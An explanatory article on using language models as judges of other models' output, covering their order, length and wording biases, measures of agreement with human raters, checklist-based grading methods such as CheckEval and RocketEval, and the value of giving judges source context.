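# Making language-model judges more reliable with checklists and added context

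## How language models judge text and how their agreement with people is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model used to grade, compare or check another system's output. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply. Companies and researchers use judges to rank chatbots, look for errors in summaries and screen answers for harmful content, mostly because having people do the same work is slow and expensive. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and some papers call the judge an "autorater" or an "evaluator".

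It is harder to know how far to trust a language model's verdicts, because they can change with the wording of the request and the order in which answers appear. People most often defend a judge by citing the percentage of cases on which it agrees with human raters, but that percentage can be high even for a judge that never finds a fault.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge works from a prompt, which holds an instruction, the output in question and whatever else the prompt's author thought relevant. A minimal prompt for checking a summary might read:

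> Below are a news article and a summary of it. Does the article support every statement in the summary? Reply with "Yes" or "No" only.
>
> Article: [full text]
>
> Summary: [full text]

The judge's output is also text. Here it is a single word, but elsewhere it is a number, a letter, or a paragraph of explanation that ends in a verdict. In this simple set-up, the judge can use only the prompt and what it learned in training. If the prompt leaves out the article, the judge must rely on its training, and if the prompt doesn't define what counts as good, the judge must supply the criteria too.

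This prompt is a case of direct scoring, in which the judge rates a single output as pass or fail or on a scale such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. A prompt in either format can also include a reference answer, one known to be acceptable, for the judge to compare against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which established the practice of using language models as judges, describes these three formats and their drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing 20 chatbots takes 190 pairings. Direct scoring avoids that, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may drift when the judge model changes. Reference answers helped most with mathematics, where GPT-4, then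 OpenAI's strongest model, would accept a wrong solution to a problem that it could solve when asked separately.

The formats also suit different questions. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends direct scoring for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and pairwise comparison for tone or persuasiveness. Pairwise comparison is less useful for judging faithfulness because the more faithful of two summaries may still contain errors.

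### Where the practice comes from

Older automatic scores, such as ROUGE, count the words that an output shares with a reference text. They work poorly for chatbot replies to open questions, because two good replies may share few words. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that users strongly preferred chatbots with extra training in conversation over the base models they were built from, yet the two scored nearly the same on standard multiple-choice tests. Human votes captured the difference but were slow and expensive to collect.

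They therefore tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for the voters. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On the first part of each question, two people agreed 63% of the time when ties counted as a verdict and 81% of the time without ties. GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without them, compared with 33% and 50% for random guessing.

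These figures became the standard argument for using language models as judges. They are real evidence, but the higher pair should be interpreted cautiously. Dropping ties removed about a third of the votes, presumably the close calls. Agreement between GPT-4 and people also depended on which models were being compared, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones, so a judge can score high simply because the pairs are easy.

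### How verdicts go wrong

The best-known fault of language-model judges is that their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had one model answer each question twice, so that the two answers were about equally good, and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so in 24% and mostly chose whichever answer came first. The usual fix is to ask again with the answers swapped and count a win only when both verdicts agree.

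Newer judges do much better, at least on some material. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026) sent the same prompts to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They measured how many more verdicts per hundred changed after a swap than after a plain repeat of the prompt. The difference was 37 and 21 for the two older judges, and no more than 6 for any of the newer ones.

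Position bias persists when the outputs are nearly equal in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, all trimmed to the same relative length. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when the judge can find no difference in quality. That is plausible and would partly reconcile the two studies, but their judges were also older or smaller models than those in the other study, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the material being judged.

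In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released between 2024 and early 2026 for order bias. They measured it as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that went to the answer shown first. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Among the 16 judges also tested for flips, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder benchmark.

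Length bias is harder to judge, because a longer answer may be longer for a good reason. In the Guardian study, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs before trimming, when the average difference was only 13 or 14 words, and 57% after. Some of the 74% may reflect content in the extra words. Zheng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by taking answers with a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of that list, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. By 2026 the effect had reversed. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five newer judges penalized padding, enough to turn them against the better answer when it was the padded one. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench. Given these differing results, there is no longer a single length bias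 to correct for.

Rewriting an answer in an angry or mournful tone, or adding an invented citation, still affected the verdicts of the 2026 judges about as much as those of the 2024 judges. Lukassen and colleagues concede that the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and that marking down a fake citation is arguably good judgement. Evidence that judges favour their own writing is weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to determine whether judges favour their own answers. Zarei and colleagues found no such effect overall in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries.

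The wording of the prompt also affects how consistently a model judges text. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took standard judge prompts and wrote four rewordings of each. For instance, one version asks whether a response is "understandable" and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They tested all five wordings with five judge models on 12 datasets and measured agreement with kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When they ran one fixed prompt five times, kappa was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the version of the measure. Across wordings, it fell to 0.24 overall and averaged 0.40 within individual judge models. The within-model average is the safer estimate of the effect of wording alone. Kappa was 0.80 for ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions.

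Rewording hurt some judging tasks more than others. Judges checking whether an answer rested on the supplied evidence reached 0.69 across wordings, while judges giving a general quality score from 1 to 10 reached 0.28. Rewording could also change which system ranked first. A new wording changed 43% of the rank positions when judges marked answers to factual questions against a reference, but none in one set of everyday dialogues.

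This result has two caveats. Some of the "rewordings" also change the criteria. For the general quality score, one version asks about helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, while another asks about coherence and informativeness. A person might well score differently under those two instructions, so part of the instability may come from poorly defined criteria. The judges were also mostly models from 2024 and 2025. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the amount of detail in the prompt for ten reasoning models, most of them from 2026, and found that accuracy barely changed (it averaged 96.5%, on a task where the judge also saw the verified answer). However, with detailed prompts, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points.

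### Giving the same verdict and giving the right one

In this literature, a "reliable" judge can mean one that gives the same verdict when given the same case again, or one whose verdicts are correct. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless.

Many judges have failed even the easier test of repeating their own verdicts. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each on identical prompts. On MT-Bench, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. The five 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on everyday user questions. This suggests progress, though the two tests differ in material and method.

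Haldar and Hockenmaier tried to make model judges consistent by switching off the randomness in how they pick their words. On a task of spotting factual errors in summaries, all three models then agreed with human labels slightly less than in the average single run with randomness on. Taking the majority verdict of three ordinary runs raised agreement by one to three points. The variation between runs evidently carried some information about which cases were doubtful, and switching off the randomness discarded it.

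A judge can also be consistent but biased, which is harder to notice. Of the 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest order bias, yet it also gave the most consistent judgments when repeating the same task, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Zheng and colleagues had warned in 2023 that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy," after worked examples in the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent.

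### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually check whether a judge's verdicts are right by comparing them with human labels, which have their own limits. Human agreement here means how closely a judge's verdicts match those of human raters. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can rank the same judges differently.

**Percent agreement** is the share of cases on which judge and human give the same label. It includes agreement that would occur by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate that when one label covers 95% of cases, two raters assigning labels at random in that proportion would still agree 90.5% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Whether 0.83 is good depends on how common the rarer label was.

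**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human each mark 100 answers. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each passing five that the other fails. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each passes 90 answers in all, so by chance both would pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb.

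The next table compares this judge with two others that have the same raw agreement. One passes every answer, and the other is tested on a set in which half the answers are faulty. A miss is a faulty answer that the judge passes, and a false alarm is a correct answer that it marks as faulty. The last column gives balanced accuracy, defined below.

| Judge | Both pass | Both fail | Misses | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
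|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Passes everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Half the answers faulty | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A judge that passes everything gets a low kappa. But kappa also depends on how common faults are in the test set, so a kappa from one dataset doesn't carry over to another. When nearly every label is the same, kappa can be close to zero even if the raters almost always agree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, because its human annotators agreed on 49 of 50 items in one set and the labels were lopsided by design. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa, since in safety tests almost every answer to a question such as "did the model refuse?" may be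 "no". A low kappa on such a set may mean only that the rarer label appeared too few times to support a conclusion.

Ties can also widen the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the drop to chance. Chance alone cannot account for it. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement is about a third, and correcting for it would lower 0.85 only to about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes the cases that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the difference probably comes from how the judges handled ties.

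**Krippendorff's alpha** also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters and simple labels, it nearly equals kappa (0.45 in the worked example). Its advantage is that it handles any number of raters, allows missing labels, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Researchers commonly consider 0.8 good agreement. Alpha has the same problem as kappa when labels are lopsided, and its value depends on how the researcher weighs near misses. Neither measure shows which rater was wrong when two disagree.

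**Rank correlation** suits scores on a scale. Spearman's rho compares each output's position in the judge's ranking with its position in the human ranking. Kendall's tau compares the number of output pairs that both raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both measures run from −1 to 1. Neither depends on the level of the scores. If people give three answers 1, 2 and 3 out of 5 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, yet a pass mark of 3 would fail two of the answers on the human scores and none on the judge's. Correlations over a whole dataset can also hide individual errors. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, rewording the prompt changed many verdicts, but the ordinary correlation with human scores, computed on the scores themselves rather than their ranks, changed by at most 0.02.

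**Balanced accuracy** treats the human labels as correct and averages the share of faulty items a judge catches and the share of correct items it passes. Random guessing gives an expected score of 0.5, however rare the faults are. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that it is the right measure for choosing a judge, and illustrate this with two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the clean responses. Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most responses are clean and B passes more of them. B also has the higher kappa, 0.42 to 0.38, when it is calculated from the same counts, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

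They side with A because people mostly use judges to compare systems. If one chatbot breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge will report a smaller gap. The reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by a factor, which is the share of violations the judge catches minus the share of clean responses it wrongly flags. This factor is about 0.61 for A, so A reports a gap of about 6 points, while B reports 5. The factor always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the judge with the higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true gap.

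That argument holds for comparing systems but is weaker for other uses. Judge A caught 63 violations but also raised 133 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. A team that had to review each flag by hand might prefer judge B. Balanced accuracy can hide this kind of difference. A judge that catches every fault but wrongly flags half the good answers scores 0.75, the same as a judge that misses half the faults but flags no good answers. Reporting the two shares separately shows the difference and requires only one extra number.

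### Four remedies

Proposals for better judges differ on what a judge lacks. If it lacks criteria, the remedy is a checklist, a set of separate yes-or-no questions whose answers combine into a verdict. If it lacks information, the prompt should supply the source text, a reference answer or the user's circumstances. If it lacks skill, developers can train it to reason through a case before it decides. If it lacks a standard that only people can supply, people have to set that standard and correct the judge against it.

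## The case for replacing one overall score with a checklist

A judge model that rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 needs a definition of coherence and a way to tell a 3 from a 4. Prompts rarely provide either, so each model applies its own standard, and two models can find the same flaws in a summary but score it differently. Supporters of checklists want to take the choice of standard away from the judge, so they replace the rating with narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary presents its information in a logical order. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes this as a change from asking "how much" to asking "whether".

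Some evidence suggests that judges use fine scales badly. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark, ELITR-Bench, on which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its grades separated only three levels of quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. These results count against ten-point scales more than against the five-point scales that checklists usually replace. The case against five-point scales depends more on whether different judges use them the same way.

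### One answer graded both ways

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a notice of under 60 words. It should tell tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to noon, ask them to store some beforehand, and give the caretaker's number, 555 0142. The chatbot writes:

> Dear residents, we are sorry to let you know that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. while we repair a pipe. Please fill a few bottles beforehand. If you have any questions, call the caretaker. Thank you for your patience.

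One judge might give this 4 out of 5 because it is clear, polite and nearly complete. Another might give it 2 because a notice with the wrong hours fails at its main job. Both scores are defensible, and neither shows the landlord what to fix. A six-item checklist does:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the notice say that the water will be off on Tuesday? | Yes |
| Does it give the hours as 9 a.m. to noon? | No |
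| Does it ask tenants to store water beforehand? | Yes |
| Does it include the caretaker's number? | No |
| Is it under 60 words? | Yes |
| Is it polite? | Yes |

Four of the six answers are yes, for a score of 0.67. The two judges who disagreed about the overall score would probably agree on all six answers, because they differed only on how much the wrong hours matter. With a checklist, whoever chooses the rule for combining the answers decides that.

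The list also misses the chatbot's made-up pipe repair, because none of its questions cover invented details. A judge giving an overall score might have marked the reply down for it.

### How CheckEval builds its questions

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this argument most fully in *CheckEval*. They blame low agreement between judges on rating scales in which a dimension such as fluency mixes several criteria and neighbouring scores have no clear boundary. Their method has five steps.

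1. People choose the quality dimensions and divide each into sub-dimensions. For summaries, coherence becomes staying on topic, logical flow and a consistent point of view. Lee and colleagues kept this step for people because models tended to confuse one dimension with another, such as coherence with fluency.
2. People write seed questions for each sub-dimension, worded so that "yes" always means better.
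3. GPT-4o expands the seeds in two ways. Diversification adds questions from other angles, and elaboration adds more specific ones. Starting from a question about whether all words are spelled correctly, diversification gives one about sentence fragments, and elaboration gives one about the spelling of proper nouns.
4. GPT-4o filters the list, removing questions that repeat each other, stray from the dimension or dwell on trivial points.
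5. The judge reads the source and the output, then answers the questions in batches. The score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

For the coherence of summaries, three seed questions grew to 23. The full list for summaries, covering coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, has 113.

The automated steps added little. The filter removed nine of 122 questions for summaries and one of 106 for dialogue, and leaving it out changed the average correlation with human ratings by at most 0.01. Leaving out the expansion lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.46 on summaries and from 0.55 to 0.53 on dialogue. A team short of time could apparently get most of the benefit from the 15 summary questions that people wrote.

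### What CheckEval improved

Lee and colleagues tested the method with 12 judge models, all from 2024 or earlier, on two sets of human-rated text, the news summaries in SummEval and the conversational replies in Topical-Chat. They mainly compared it with G-Eval, a widely used prompt that has the judge give one score per dimension, from 1 to 5 on SummEval and mostly from 1 to 3 on Topical-Chat.

Inter-judge agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by an average of 0.45 across the six groupings of judges that the paper reports. For all 12 judges together, alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. Kappa rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.34 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat.

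This difference between the two measures is suspicious. Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's scores into yes-or-no labels to check whether the gain came merely from having fewer possible answers. Alpha and kappa should nearly coincide on such labels, yet for the large open models on Topical-Chat, alpha was 0.01 and kappa was 0.57. One of the calculations is probably wrong, and the kappa gains are the more cautious estimate. By kappa, the conversion alone produced about a third of the checklist's gain on SummEval, and all of it among each method's three best judges on Topical-Chat. The checklist therefore seems to have made judges more consistent on summaries, but the evidence is weaker for dialogue. Small judges agreed little with one another even with the checklist, with a kappa of 0.24 on SummEval and 0.17 on Topical-Chat.

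Agreement between judges would be of little use if they all disagreed with human raters. The next table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings for six of the judges and the average for all 12.

| Judge | SummEval, score | SummEval, checklist | Topical-Chat, score | Topical-Chat, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
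| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The checklist mostly helped judges that did badly with a score. Mistral-Small gained the most on SummEval, 0.27, while GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.01. But a judge can do badly with a score without being a weak model. GPT-4o scored below the smaller GPT-4o mini on SummEval when both used G-Eval (0.32 against 0.45), perhaps because the G-Eval prompt suited it poorly. The checklist also lowered Mistral-Small's result on Topical-Chat by 0.11. The safest conclusion is that a checklist makes the choice of judge matter less.

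Lee and colleagues also had three people apply the checklist to 20 summaries. These people's checklist scores correlated at 0.72 or 0.73 with those of three large judge models, but at only 0.69 with the original human ratings of the same summaries. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a checklist and a rating scale measure slightly different things even when people use both. Some of the disagreement between a checklist judge and human ratings may therefore come from the checklist's questions.

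A checklist also shows why a reply lost points. In one Topical-Chat example, a chatbot was told that a bad Creed concert had ended in a lawsuit and called it "really cool". G-Eval gave the reply 2 out of 5 for naturalness, without a reason. The checklist gave it seven yeses out of eight, with the one "no" for straying from the topic. That was closer to the human raters, who gave the reply full marks. A reader who thinks the raters were too generous can at least see which question to make stricter.

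### Writing questions for each task

CheckEval asks the same questions about every summary. The questions need to be written only once and the scores are comparable, but no general list could include a question about the hours in the landlord's notice. The alternative is to write a new checklist for each task.

For *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), experts wrote 2,250 yes-or-no questions by hand for 500 instructions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. This instruction has eight questions, and the answer to the one about length is "no" if even one review runs to two sentences. A chatbot's score is the number of yes answers across all the instructions divided by the total number of questions, so an instruction with eight questions counts for more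 than one with three.

The study also directly supports the argument against rating scales, because its raters were people. Three experts graded several chatbots' answers to 50 instructions, first from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of grades to compare pairs of chatbots and decide which had done better or whether they had tied. The experts' agreement on these comparisons, measured by kappa, was 0.28 with the scores and 0.53 with the questions. Some of the improvement may have come from the order of grading, since the experts had already read the chatbots' answers by the time they used the questions.

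Some narrowly worded questions are still open to interpretation. One of the simpler instructions is to create a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, and one item on its checklist is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues single this out as a requirement people will struggle to agree on. "Is it polite?" in the landlord's checklist has the same problem.

Writing questions by hand is slow, so TICK, a method that Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a model write them. It prompts the model for two to eight yes-or-no questions per task, according to Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, who also found that checklists do not always help. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a toolkit that includes both TICK and CheckEval, tested the approach with newer models on 100 pairs of responses.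 GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and GPT-5 answered them. The response that people preferred got the higher score in 75% of pairs, well above chance.

A model may write better checklist questions if it sees some sample answers first. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared checklists written with and without sample answers. The checklists written with samples were more objective and more often limited each question to one requirement, although the grader was itself a model, GPT-4o.

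### How RocketEval gets usable grades from small judges

Small models are cheap to run but make poor judges. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that asking small judges to write an analysis before scoring made little difference, but giving them GPT-4o's analysis to read helped a lot. With it, Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model in this test, went from 36% to 58% agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another strong judge. The small judges evidently could not produce a good analysis themselves, even though they could use one to score.

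Breaking the analysis into yes-or-no questions showed where it went wrong. When Wei and colleagues asked Qwen2-1.5B each question three times, its answers conflicted on more than half of them. Earlier answers also influenced later ones. When the researchers filled in all the preceding answers as "yes" and then as "no", the next answer often changed, and it did so more often further down the list.

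RocketEval addresses each of these problems separately. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions for each task, which it needs to do only once. The small judge then answers each question in its own prompt, so that no earlier answer can affect it. The method also uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two possible replies:

item score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the item scores 0.75. The final score is the average over all items. An unsure answer scores near 0.5, so it distorts the average less than a confident wrong answer would. If graded examples are available, a statistical model can learn from them how much weight to give each item.

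Wei and colleagues compared this with an overall score and with a fixed list of six questions about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The table shows agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, counting ties. Random guessing would agree with people 33% of the time, people agreed with each other 65% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with people 67% of the time.

| Judge | Analysis, then overall score | Six fixed questions | Questions for each task |
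|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

With a checklist, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from chance to near-human agreement, but Llama-3.2-1B stayed at chance, so a checklist doesn't help every small model. The fixed list made the two largest of these judges worse, but this isn't a fair test of fixed lists in general because its six questions about broad qualities are about as vague as a rating. CheckEval has at least 20 narrower questions for each dimension.

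Another reason the task-specific questions worked so well is that many of them contain the answer. For an engineering problem about a pressurised cylinder, one question asked whether the response gave a tangential stress of 375 MPa. The small judge only had to look for that number, not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues describe the questions as a way of passing on a stronger model's knowledge. Part of RocketEval's gain therefore comes from extra information rather than from splitting up the judgement. This also means the small judge will mark correct answers as faulty if GPT-4o gets a problem wrong.

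In RocketEval's best-known result, Gemma-2-2B used checklists to rank 12 chatbots on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, compared with 0.818 when it used overall scores. But on individual MT-Bench comparisons, the same judge agreed with people only 58% of the time. Many of its errors presumably cancel out over a thousand requests, so it can be useful for ranking chatbots even though its judgment of any single answer is unreliable.

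By the paper's estimate, running WildBench 1,000 times would cost $3,400 with GPT-4o as the judge and $71 with Llama-3-8B, including about $3 for writing the checklists.

### Combining the answers

Checklist answers need a combining rule before they become a verdict. Three are common:

- **Share of yes:** the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions. Every question counts equally.
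- **Weighted sum:** each question has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the yes answers divided by the highest possible total.
- **All must pass:** the output passes only if every answer is yes.

Suppose a second chatbot writes a notice with the right day, hours, request and phone number, but the notice is curt and 75 words long. The weights below are 5 each for the day and the hours, 3 each for storing water and the phone number, and 1 each for length and politeness.

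| Rule | First notice (wrong hours, no number) | Second notice (too long, curt) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Weighted sum | 10/18 = 0.56 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| All must pass | Fail | Fail |

Only the weighted sum separates a notice that would mislead tenants from one that would merely annoy them. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) reports that most rubric judges weight every question equally, and objects that an uncertain answer then counts as much as a certain one. Ties like the one in the table are common when a score counts yes answers, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). Using the probability of "yes", as RocketEval does, can break these ties. But a confident judge gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the score is again roughly a count. The technique should therefore help most with small, unsure judges.

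Weights can also be negative. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights from −5 to 5 to grade "deep research" systems, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. Criteria with a weight of at least 4 in either direction are mandatory, and the rest are optional. The score is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights, so a serious error subtracts from credit earned elsewhere. Adding a seventh question for the landlord, "Does the notice state anything that the request did not supply?", weighted −2, would penalize the invented pipe repair and lower the first notice's score from 0.56 to 8/18, or 0.44.

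The all-must-pass rule suits non-negotiable requirements, such as legal wording, but false alarms add up. If a judge wrongly answers "no" to 2% of questions that deserve a "yes", and these errors are independent, a flawless output passes a 20-question checklist only about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

Elaborate rules for combining the answers have brought little improvement. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and answers fixed and varied only the weighting and grouping. Accuracy in picking the better of two responses stayed between 71% and 73%. Lee and colleagues learned a weight for each CheckEval question from a fifth of the SummEval data, and the scores of 10 of the 12 judges then correlated slightly less well with people's ratings.

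These averages hide the cases in which the rule for combining criteria decides the result. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which two travel plans pass different criteria, and two sets of weights, both allowed by the rubric, produce different winners. In a controlled test, judges were told to withhold a verdict whenever each of two options was better on some criterion, but they sometimes picked a winner anyway. In all 577 cases where they picked a winner and kept the same choice after the order was changed, they chose the option that passed more criteria, even though the instructions had ruled out deciding that way. A judge without a stated combining rule may well fall back on counting, and someone reading the verdict could not tell.

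### Why yes or no

Lee and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions suit long texts poorly, because a text may be clear in its first half and muddled in its second. Such questions can also give all weak texts similarly low scores. One fix is to allow partial credit. In ResearchRubrics, the judge gives each criterion 1 point if it is satisfied, 0.5 if it is partially satisfied and 0 if it is not.

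Judges agreed with people less when they could give partial credit. Sharma and colleagues had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, and nine people graded three systems' reports against them. The judges were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a judge matches people on each possible verdict. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels, including partial credit, and from 0.72 to 0.76 with only yes or no, about 0.2 higher.

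Some of that difference comes from reducing three labels to two. Sharma and colleagues got the yes-or-no verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes any disagreement between those two labels. Two labels are also easier to match by chance. If all labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three. The result shows that judges and people often disagree about what counts as partial, but it doesn't show that judges reason better with only two choices.

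The meaning of the third level seems to matter too. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, separates requirements that a response fails to meet from those it contradicts. Agreement between pairs of judge verdicts was 94.1% with two labels and 92.3% with three. These figures measure agreement among judges, so they aren't directly comparable with the ResearchRubrics figures. Still, the small drop suggests that a third label does little harm when it marks a different kind of failure. "Partially" marks a degree, which brings back the problem that checklists were supposed to remove.

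Sharma and colleagues also tested the wording of the criteria. Adding a few brief examples to a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised agreement with human graders by one to four points. Having a model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. They attribute the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. The human graders probably worked from the original wording, so some of the drop may also come from the model judges answering a different question than the graders did.

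The drop contrasts with the slight gain from model expansion in CheckEval, where GPT-4o added short questions but left the ones people had written intact. In ResearchRubrics, the model rewrote the criteria themselves, and each qualifier it added was another requirement that a report could fail to meet.

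## The case for showing the judge more of the context

The landlord's checklist exposed the wrong hours only because its author had copied "9 a.m. to noon" from the request into one of the questions. A judge given only the notice and an instruction to check its accuracy would have had no reason to mark 2 p.m. as wrong. Many faults are mismatches between an output and something outside it. Even with criteria that specify what to look for, a judge cannot detect these mismatches unless it has seen the relevant outside text.

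*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot answers in which people have marked the errors. The chatbots search for relevant passages and base their answers on them. In one case, someone wanted to know how much it usually costs to put a second floor on a house. The chatbot found three passages but replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. The annotators marked this as an error because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the reply, it found no errors in any of three runs. When they added the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the price range.

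The same reply would have been correct if the passages had been different. A judge that sees only the reply must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however capable it is. If a share p of the replies that look the same to a judge are faulty, its accuracy on those replies can be no higher than the larger of p and 1 − p.

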